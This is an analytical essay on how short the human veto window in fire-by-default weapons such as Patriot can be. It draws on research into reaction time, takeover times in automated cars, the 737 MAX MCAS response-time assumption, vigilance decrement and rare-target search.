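# How short can a veto window be? Human reaction time, vigilance and automation bias in the supervision of weapons

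## What a veto window is and what must happen inside it

A veto window is the time between a weapon system's announcement that it will engage a target and the last moment when a human can stop it. Only weapons that fire by default have such a window. The computer selects a target, shows it to an operator and launches unless the operator cancels. Most of these weapons defend ships, bases or cities against missiles and aircraft, which can arrive too fast for a crew to make each decision by hand. For example, the crew of Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, can set it to hold fire until they approve each launch, or to fire unless they object. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, estimate that the second setting gives the crew about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

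The veto is meant to prevent a wrong engagement, meaning an attack on something that should not be attacked, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft. An operator with a cancel button may still fail to use it in time, because they may be looking elsewhere, see nothing wrong, or recognize the error just after launch. How short the window can be depends on how often operators notice the engagement, recognize that it is wrong and cancel it before the window closes.

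### From radar contact to launch

An engagement runs in four steps. First, a sensor, usually a radar, detects an object, and software joins the successive returns into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. Second, the software classifies the object by comparing the track's speed, height and path with those of known threats, and the system may send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer. Third, the system proposes an engagement by assigning a weapon to the track and showing the operator that it is about to fire. Fourth, it launches the weapon. The veto window opens with the proposal and usually closes at launch, though it lasts slightly longer if the crew can order the missile to destroy itself in flight.

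Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, attribute Patriot's attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 Iraq war, to misclassified tracks. Misclassification is an error in the second step, but the operator's veto comes after the third. The operator is therefore checking a conclusion the software has already reached, on a display the same software has filled in.

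Hawley and colleagues also describe how the work came to be divided this way. Gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so commanders had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each intruder, and to coordinate those units with fighter aircraft in the same airspace. A computer system called Missile Minder began to recommend which unit should engage each threat. Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, put that decision logic into the weapon itself. Because threats approach ever faster, Hawley and colleagues see no practical alternative to automated support.

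An example with invented figures shows why a missile's speed matters so much. Suppose a radar detects a missile at 20 kilometres, the defenders must destroy it at least 3 kilometres away, and their interceptor needs 5 seconds to fly that far. The system also needs 10 seconds to build a track and classify the missile. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers the 17 kilometres in about 57 seconds, which leaves the operator about 42 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it covers them in about 19 seconds, which leaves about 4. Designers can set a shorter window than this, but they can lengthen it only by detecting the missile earlier, classifying it faster or accepting an interception closer to the defenders.

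### Ten levels of automation

Researchers usually use a ten-step scale to describe how decisions are divided between a human and a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles, and researchers have since applied it to cockpits, control rooms and weapons.

| Level | What the computer does |
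|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out that action if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto, then carries out the action |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
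| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Level 5 is management by consent, which writers on weapons also call having a human in the loop. Level 6, which includes veto windows, is management by exception, or having a human on the loop. At level 7 and above, the human learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

The phrase "management by exception" is older than computers. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to early writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 advised that a manager should receive only condensed reports, with an assistant marking the especially good and bad departures from the average. In the mid-1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a machine. Dekker and Woods studied a proposal for air traffic control in which pilots would choose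 their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Supervising a weapon at level 6 is the same job made harder by a countdown, which the controllers would not face.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole weapon. Cummings and colleagues, following Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, explain that acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each have its own level. Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, so a crew can leave identification to the computer and still approve every launch. That is nominally level 5, but the approval adds little if the crew has no independent information about what the track is. Crews also move between levels as the threat changes. Hawley and colleagues give the example of a Patriot operator who switches from consent to automatic fire when the target is a ballistic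 missile.

The two modes differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under consent, a distracted or undecided operator lets a threat through, while under exception the same lapse lets the launch go ahead, whatever the target is.

In the survey behind *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots expressed a strong preference for management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was less critical. Air defence combines severe time pressure and high workload with tasks that are always critical, so the pilots' answers do not clearly favour either approach for it.

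Operators can also miss problems when a machine needs their approval to act. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* describes an experiment in which 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them new clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance held incompatible goals or because the flight computers implemented it wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action stand. They were supervising a flight computer rather than a missile battery, but judging a machine's proposal in limited time is close to the task that a veto requires. Moving a weapon from level 6 to level 5 changes what happens if the operator does nothing, but it doesn't make that task easier.

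### What the operator has to do

The window has to hold five things: noticing, diagnosing, deciding, acting and system delay.

Noticing means becoming aware that a particular proposal needs attention, which takes more than looking at the right display. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review of airliner research, cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson also reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only whether the instruments match what they expect, so they are less likely to catch an action they did not expect. A wrong engagement is hard to notice for the same reason, since the operator's screen shows an ordinary proposal against what it labels an ordinary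 threat.

Diagnosing means working out that the proposal is wrong. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from normal in the thing under control, from an exception, which is a judgement that the person or machine in charge is handling the situation badly. In weapons supervision, a friendly aircraft straying from its assigned corridor is an anomaly, and the judgement that the computer has mistaken it for an enemy is an exception. To make that judgement, the operator must know what the aircraft is and how the computer has classified it, and must have been following the track before the proposal appeared. An operator who starts from nothing when the alert sounds must reconstruct the track's whole history inside the window.

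Before an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, its pilots noticed that something was opposing them but never diagnosed what it was. According to Olson, the copilot had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, so the automatic systems were commanding a climb while the pilots tried to land. The autopilot's design at the time also prevented them from overriding it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

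The supervisor must then decide whether to intervene, which takes time that no training removes completely. Dekker and Woods summarise the trade-off described by supervisory control theorists: the longer the supervisor gathers evidence, the more accurate the assessment and the harder the intervention. They put air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through a series of invented future incidents and found that intervening early was hard to justify and added to the controller's workload, while intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already going wrong. They also cite a 1976 study of newly automated steel plants, where supervisors who did not know how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections often let faults grow. With a weapon, the supervisor can hesitate only until launch.

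Acting, which means finding and pressing the control or telling a colleague to do so, is the smallest part. System delay is the time the weapon needs to register the command and carry it out. Neither takes long, but a window of a few seconds leaves little time for them, and passing an order from one crew member to another uses up part of it. Engagement tempo, the number of engagements per minute that one operator must supervise, can shorten the window further, because the operator may still be busy with one proposal after the window for the next has opened.

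### Two ways to be wrong

An operator with a veto can make two mistakes. One is failing to veto a wrong engagement, so the system attacks a friendly or civilian aircraft. The other is a false veto, which cancels a correct engagement and lets a real threat through.

A false veto can let an incoming warhead reach a ship or town, because the seconds the operator spent cancelling may have been the only ones in which an interceptor could have met it. In both Gulf wars, according to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in its fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. Crews who had cancelled whenever they felt unsure would have lost some of that protection.

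Let p be the operator's estimate, given everything on the screen, that the proposed engagement is wrong. Let M be the harm from letting a wrong engagement go ahead and F the harm from a false veto. Cancelling is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the operator should cancel as soon as a mistake is more likely than not. If a leaked missile would do four times the harm of shooting down the friendly aircraft, the operator should cancel only when at least 80 per cent sure of a mistake. If the aircraft might be a full airliner, and shooting it down would be ten times worse than a leaked missile, the operator should cancel when the chance of a mistake is above about 9 per cent.

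These ratios are invented, and nobody does this calculation in ten seconds. But the formula explains why a conscientious operator may have doubts and still let the launch proceed. It also shows why the same operator ought to behave differently on a quiet day near a civil air route than during a missile raid, which is difficult if the response is a habit formed in training.

### The chance of a successful veto

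The five parts combine into a simple estimate of how often a human stops a wrong engagement:

P(successful veto) = P(noticed) × P(judged wrong, given noticed) × P(response time is within the window)

Response time here covers diagnosing, deciding, acting and system delay. The following numbers illustrate how the formula behaves and do not come from an experiment. Suppose the operator notices 80 per cent of wrong engagements and correctly judges 70 per cent of those to be wrong. Suppose also that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 seconds and a spread (sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.6. About two thirds of responses then fall between 3.3 and 10.9 seconds. Analysts often use this distribution for human response times because it has no values below zero and a long tail of slow responses. The median is a placeholder, because measured times for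 drivers and pilots who take over from automation vary a good deal from task to task.

| Veto window | Share of responses in time | Chance of a successful veto |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 s | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 s | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 15 s | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 20 s | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Each extra second between 3 and 10 seconds helps a great deal. After that the curve flattens, and it can never rise above 0.56, the limit set by attention and judgement (0.8 × 0.7). Even an hour would not help an operator who misses the error, or who notices the proposal but believes the computer.

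The best remedy therefore depends on the length of the veto window. At 10 seconds, raising the noticing rate from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the chance of stopping a wrong engagement from 0.45 to 0.53, nearly as much as doubling the window would. At 3 seconds the same improvement does almost nothing, and even an operator with perfect attention and judgement would stop only about one wrong engagement in eight. Equipment delay also matters most when the window is short. If the weapon takes 2 seconds longer to respond to a veto than the example assumes, a 5-second window works like a 3-second one and the chance falls from 0.21 to 0.07.

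The formula's weakness is that it treats judgement as fixed, when a longer window might improve it. An operator with two minutes could radio a neighbouring unit or the air traffic authorities and judge better, which would raise the ceiling. Cummings and colleagues consider Patriot's 15 seconds too short to sort out false targets and also settle questions of friend or foe through other channels, which suggests that the fixed ceiling is a fair approximation for windows of that length. For windows of minutes it would be too pessimistic. The formula may also be too optimistic for short windows, since the engagements that an operator judges correctly may be the ones that took the longest thought.

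The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses nearly the same calculation in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating the probability that reactor staff fail at a necessary action. The method breaks the action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pc is the chance of a mental or physical slip given enough time, and Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. In the veto example, Pc is 0.44. With a 5-second window, Pt is 0.62 and the overall chance of failure is 0.79, which is 1 minus the 0.21 in the table.

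The reactor method is more careful in that it also treats the time available as uncertain. This suits weapons, since a fast target leaves a shorter window than a slow one and the operator may not know which kind is coming. Good values for Pt are difficult to get even in the nuclear field. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways to determine it, as part of a wider check of the method's technical basis.

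### Reading an override rate

Armies can measure the override rate, the share of system-proposed engagements that operators cancel. A very low rate does not by itself prove that nobody is really checking, because a system that is nearly always right should rarely be overridden.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one proposal in a thousand is wrong. A perfect supervisor would cancel 0.1 per cent of proposals, and an operator who never looked at the screen would cancel none. Over a hundred engagements, there is about a 90 per cent chance that every proposal would be correct, so that the two would leave identical records.

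A higher override rate is no more reassuring. An operator who stops 45 per cent of wrong engagements, as in the 10-second row of the table, and also cancels 1 per cent of correct ones has an override rate of just over 1 per cent, ten times the ideal. More than half of the wrong engagements still go ahead, and of every 23 vetoes, only about one stops a mistake while the other 22 let a threat through.

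The count is informative only when someone knows which proposals were wrong. Staff can arrange this in an exercise by planting errors. Out of a hundred planted wrong engagements, the operator in the 10-second row would cancel about 45 and the absent operator none, so the difference would be plain within a day. The test is still easier than the real job, because a crew that expects several planted errors in an afternoon will watch more closely than one that has seen none for months.

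## Taking over a car or an airliner: how long people need

Partly automated cars and modern airliners also rely on a person to correct a machine within seconds. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers doing this, mostly in simulators. The drivers weren't supervising weapons, but their times give a realistic range for the response-time part of the veto formula.

### Reaction time in the laboratory

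The fastest human response is a simple reaction, where a person waits for one signal and presses one button. Young adults take about 0.2 seconds to press a key when a light comes on, and slightly less when they hear a sound.

Having to choose takes longer. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that average response time rises in a straight line with the amount of information in the signal, a relation that psychologists call the Hick-Hyman law. For n equally likely signals, each with its own key:

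RT = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is the time for everything except choosing, about 0.2 seconds, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of possible signals, often around 0.15 seconds. Responding to one of two possible signals therefore takes about 0.35 seconds, and responding to one of eight takes about 0.65. Practice and a natural match between signal and key both reduce b.

People respond more slowly to signals they do not expect. When some signals are rarer than others, the time to respond to a signal of probability p is a + b × log₂(1/p). If one engagement in a thousand is wrong, the formula gives about 1.7 seconds to respond to it. Hyman did not test signals nearly that rare, so the estimate is reliable only for the direction of the effect.

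A third kind of experiment measures how quickly people can cancel an action already begun. In a stop-signal task, a participant presses a left or right key as fast as possible when an arrow appears, but must hold back if a tone follows, as it does on a minority of trials. The later the tone, the more often participants fail to stop. Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained this in 1984 as a race between a process that produces the key press and a process that stops it. Their model is used to estimate the stopping time, which can't be measured directly because a successful stop produces no key press to time. Suppose a participant's median key press comes 0.45 seconds after the arrow, and a tone at 0.25 seconds lets them stop half the time. The model then gives a stopping time of about 0.2 seconds. Estimates for healthy young adults usually fall between 0.2 and 0.25 seconds.

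Stopping time matters most under management by consent, where an operator may notice a problem when their thumb is already moving towards the approve button. Under management by exception, the operator has to act to stop the machine, so choice reaction time is the closer measure. Being good at holding back an action may not help much with taking over control. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities and collisions during takeovers, found that working memory was the best predictor of success and that people with greater inhibitory control had a higher risk of collision.

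Simple responses stay fast even when people are busy. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers pressed a button with their thumbs whenever they heard a target sound among distractors. They responded correctly 92.6 per cent of the time, in 0.75 seconds on average.

All these experiments leave out diagnosis. The participants know that a signal is coming and what it means, and they lose nothing if they answer wrongly. An operator with a veto has to work out whether anything is wrong before choosing a response.

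### Drivers who must take back the wheel

When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it gives a takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard symbol. The driver's time budget is the time left before the car hits something or leaves the conditions it can manage.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared giving drivers 5 and 7 seconds to take over from an automated car. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h, told them that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal an accident in the lane, just as the takeover request sounded. A second group of 17 people drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone.

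| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to brake (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| Mean time to steer (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Mean peak acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 5 seconds of warning started to act 1 to 1.4 seconds sooner than those given 7 seconds, but three of the drivers given 5 seconds stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups only a minority checked the blind spot before changing lanes. Both groups manoeuvred more violently, with higher accelerations, than people who had been driving all along, but the difference in acceleration between the two groups was not statistically significant. The groups were small, with 15 and 13 drivers after Gold and colleagues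 excluded four who had been watching the road.

The four manual drivers in the 5-second condition reacted after 1.23 seconds on average, excluding a fifth who moved before the accident was visible. With so few drivers, the gap of nearly a second is only a rough measure of the time it takes to look up from a screen and make sense of a scene.

People take much longer when there is no emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the car, then resume control when prompted. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times (*Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*). Drivers who were reading responded more slowly and varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report a median delay of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds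 from removing time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing. Nothing required the drivers to hurry, so their times partly reflect how quickly they felt they had to act, and the slowest driver may not have needed 25.7 seconds.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 group means for take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Groups who had to keep monitoring the road averaged 2.14 seconds, against 2.80 for those whose cars allowed them to look away. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to isolate causes.

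| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
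| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A weapon crew will probably face only one wrong engagement, so an average that includes practised takeovers underestimates the time they need, unless they have rehearsed that kind of error in training. However, a weapon operator should already be watching the display with free hands, which removes one of the largest delays in the table.

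### The slow tail

A designer also needs to know how long the slowest people take, which the figure of 2.72 seconds doesn't show because it is an average of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individual participants could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

Zhang and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of how long the slowest drivers take. In the 14 studies that reported both, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution this ratio equals exp(σ²/2), so σ is about 0.48. A mean of 2.72 seconds then implies a median of 2.4 seconds, with one driver in twenty taking more than 5.3 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.4. For drivers holding a device, whose mean was 3.61 seconds, one in twenty would take more than 7.1. A single lognormal distribution probably underestimates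 the slowest times, because real drivers are doing many different tasks in many different situations.

The time to a first response also varies much less than the time to regain control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two separately in 540 trials. Drivers took between 1.95 and 5.55 seconds to press a takeover button, with a mean of 3.12, and then between 0.05 and 21.20 seconds to regain control of the car, with a mean of 3.89. A veto resembles the button press, since the operator doesn't have to steer anything afterwards.

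*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that recommended time budgets for a takeover ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers have often used 7 seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation by then. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget was 6 seconds longer than that. Most of the margin is for manoeuvring and for slower drivers. The review also concludes that outcomes get worse when the budget is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

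Cars on the road sometimes give drivers much less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles, whose takeover requests came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Both averages are shorter than the 0.75 seconds drivers needed to press a button in response to a sound they expected.

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

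Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The designers assume that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first instruction, and within 2.5 seconds if the system then strengthens or reverses it. The pilot has little to work out, because a voice announces what to do.

Even so, pilots often fall short of the assumption. In 2007 researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an analysis of how pilots in the Boston area had responded to instructions to climb, based on radar recordings. Only 13 per cent responded as promptly and strongly as the designers assumed. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved the opposite way. Some of the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided not to follow the instruction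 because they did not need to. Low compliance therefore partly reflects slowness and partly reflects pilots using their own eyes, and the two cannot be fully separated using the radar recordings.

### The response time behind the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also made an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond when it certified the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

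Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, or shut off the motor it used by flipping two cutout switches. They were like operators with a veto, except that the software acted without alerting them. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, they were also largely unaware that MCAS existed.

Press accounts of the US House committee's investigation put the assumed response time at about four seconds but disagree about its origin. CBS News describes it as Boeing's assumption, while Plane & Pilot attributes it to federal guidelines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks manufacturers to assume that the pilot will take "immediate action", but gives no number in the passage of guidance reproduced in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety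 Board (NTSB).

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. CBS News quotes the committee's finding that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds "to diagnose and respond" to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the condition catastrophic. Fortune (2020) reports that one employee emailed another that November, "The reaction time was long." The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA. One pilot's result with an early version of MCAS can't establish a typical time. But a test pilot in a simulator had better conditions than an airline crew with passengers on board, and one failure by an expert was reason enough to test more people.

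Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that the assumed response in four seconds or less was one reason why Boeing rated the failure "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, explains that this hazard assessment did not require redundant features such as a second sensor. MCAS therefore relied on one sensor at a time, which made it more likely that pilots would have to correct it.

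In 2019 the NTSB mainly criticized Boeing for testing the wrong situation. In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In the real flights that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the important problem among several alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for this, and recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

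According to flight recorder data in the NTSB's report, the first automatic nose-down movement on the Ethiopian flight lasted 9 seconds. The captain partly countered it with the trim switches about 3 seconds after it ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began, though he may have pulled on the control column sooner. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but the captain used the cutout switches only after the crew had countered several automatic movements. On the accident flight, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without shutting it off. Pilots in all three cases responded to the symptom, but working out which remedy would end it took them longest, when they managed it at all.

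### From the road to the radar screen

Takeover studies give a lower bound on the time a veto needs. On the lognormal estimate, about a third of drivers would miss a 3-second window and about 7 per cent would miss a 5-second one, even with a clear alarm and the hazard in plain view. Weapon operators might do better, since they are professionally trained and need only press a button, but this is an inference from drivers and pilots, and several other differences suggest they could do worse.

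A takeover request means that the automation has reached its limit, so the driver knows at once that they need to act. A weapon's announcement is the same for a correct engagement and a wrong one, so when the veto window opens, the operator does not know whether there is an error to find.

A driver who is unsure what to do also has a low-risk option, which is to brake. Gold and colleagues interpret heavy use of the brake as a sign that drivers had too little time, because slowing the car gives them longer to decide. A weapon operator has no equivalent, since cancelling to gain time risks a false veto.

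The most important difference between drivers and weapon operators is where their evidence comes from. A driver who looks up sees wrecked cars through the windscreen, whatever the automation has concluded about the road. A weapon operator sees a display filled in by the weapon's own software, so looking longer may only increase confidence in a mistaken label. The 737 MAX crews were partway between the two. The sensor that triggered MCAS also corrupted the readings on one side of the cockpit, but the crews could still compare those with the other pilot's instruments and feel the aircraft pushing its nose down. A weapon operator's only independent check may be a radio call, and none of these takeover times includes waiting for a reply.

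## Watching for rare errors: from Mackworth's clock to the drone control room

Drivers in takeover experiments can guess that something will happen before the session ends. A weapon crew may wait weeks for the system to propose an engagement, and may then see hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one. Long waits and rare errors both make people less likely to notice, and noticing is the first term in the veto formula. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that a US Army general asked in 2004 how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

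### Mackworth's clock

The British had the same difficulty in the Second World War. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched a screen for small blips during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter about tank crews.

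Mackworth published a laboratory version of the job in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step a second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives 12 in half an hour, so one movement in every 100 to 150 was a skip.

In a two-hour session, participants caught about 84 per cent of the skips in the first half-hour, 74 per cent in the second, 73 in the third and 72 in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. If an operator's noticing rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.80 to about 0.69, the chance of stopping a wrong engagement in the earlier 10-second example would drop from 0.45 to 0.38. Cutting the window from 10 seconds to 5 would reduce that chance far more.

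In other experiments, too, most of the loss came early in the watch. Teichner's *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed in one place, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He thought the evidence was poor because most experimenters had given participants too little practice, and few had properly measured how many signals people could detect when fresh. None of the studies met his original standards, so he relaxed them to have data to analyse.

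### Why people miss more as the watch goes on

Psychologists have offered many explanations for the decrement. In most of them, the observer runs low on mental resources, gets bored and thinks about something else, or starts to demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal.

The resource account treats watching as hard work that depletes attention. Volunteers rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, and blood flow through the arteries supplying the brain slows as detections fall, but holds steady when people look at the same display with nothing to detect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that the decrement is usually steeper when background events come quickly, even if the proportion of signals stays constant. One of Mackworth's results is hard to square with this account. After an hour, some participants received a single telephone message encouraging them to try harder, and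 Shalev reports that they improved sharply. A short call should not restore depleted attention, unless motivation can draw on some reserve.

Boredom explains the telephone call more easily. It also explains why people in Ariga and Lleras's 2011 study showed no decline when they briefly switched to another task twice during a 50-minute watch. In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people watched very complex displays, with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear. But their participants still missed many signals throughout, and other researchers found that demanding displays can make performance worse. When Harry Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal.

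The third explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates two things that a detection rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. *Beyond detection rate* makes the case for measuring both. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals reported, F is the share of non-signals wrongly reported, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. An observer who reports fewer signals and also raises fewer false alarms has probably tightened the criterion. One who reports fewer signals while false alarms stay level or rise has lost sensitivity.

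In many experiments the observers' criterion tightens, meaning they become less willing to report a signal. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds, and occasionally one disc was larger than the others. Hits and false alarms both fell with time, while sensitivity (d′) did not change. Observers may simply be learning how rare the signals are. They usually practise on a short run with many signals, then adjust when the watch itself has few. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, cites an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this idea.

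Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity falls as well. Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this decline is an artefact. In many experiments false alarms are so rare that they cannot fall any further, so when observers become more cautious, only their hits fall, and their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. When they added names of other creatures, which drew more false alarms, and calculated sensitivity from only those names and the targets, the decline in sensitivity disappeared but the shift in criterion remained.

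Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of sensitivity as an artefact. In an experiment they ran with colleagues, an index of sensitivity on which 1 is perfect fell only from 0.905 to 0.886, and simulations by other researchers show that a change in criterion alone can lower that index. They also describe a large set of laboratory and online data in which an apparent loss of sensitivity turned out, on reanalysis, to reflect lapses, moments when the participant did not respond to anything. They expect several causes to operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

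The reason an operator misses an error matters to anyone designing a veto. An alarm at each proposal can regain the attention of an operator who has lapsed, though it cannot supply the track history the operator missed. It does not help an operator who looks at the track, has a doubt and decides the doubt is too weak to act on.

### Rare targets

In Mackworth's test, observers had to notice rare signals that came without warning. A weapon system alerts its operator to every proposal, and the operator has to catch the rare wrong one. That is closer to the work of an airport screener, who must say yes or no to each bag.

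Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this kind of search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their participants looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, much like an X-ray of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The images were equally hard in all three conditions, but people who rarely found anything gave up the search sooner. In later work, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert found that people looking for rare targets also wanted stronger evidence before reporting one.

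Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand, because people who answer "no" hundreds of times get into a rhythm. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, and the prevalence effect largely vanished. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe then allowed corrections in a harder search through images of baggage, and people still missed rare targets. Even where corrections help, a weapon operator has less chance to make one, since the launch closes the window.

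Trained staff show the effect too. In 2013 Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who found a larger share of the threats when half the simulated bags contained one than when 5 per cent or fewer did. Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied much rarer targets in 2014 with data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found about 92 per cent of the items that appeared in at least 1 per cent of bags, but only about 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. The players were amateurs, so the exact figures are weak evidence about professionals. But the steep drop is worrying for the supervision of weapons, because a good system might make a mistake less than once in a thousand proposals.

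### What a rare error does to the value of a veto

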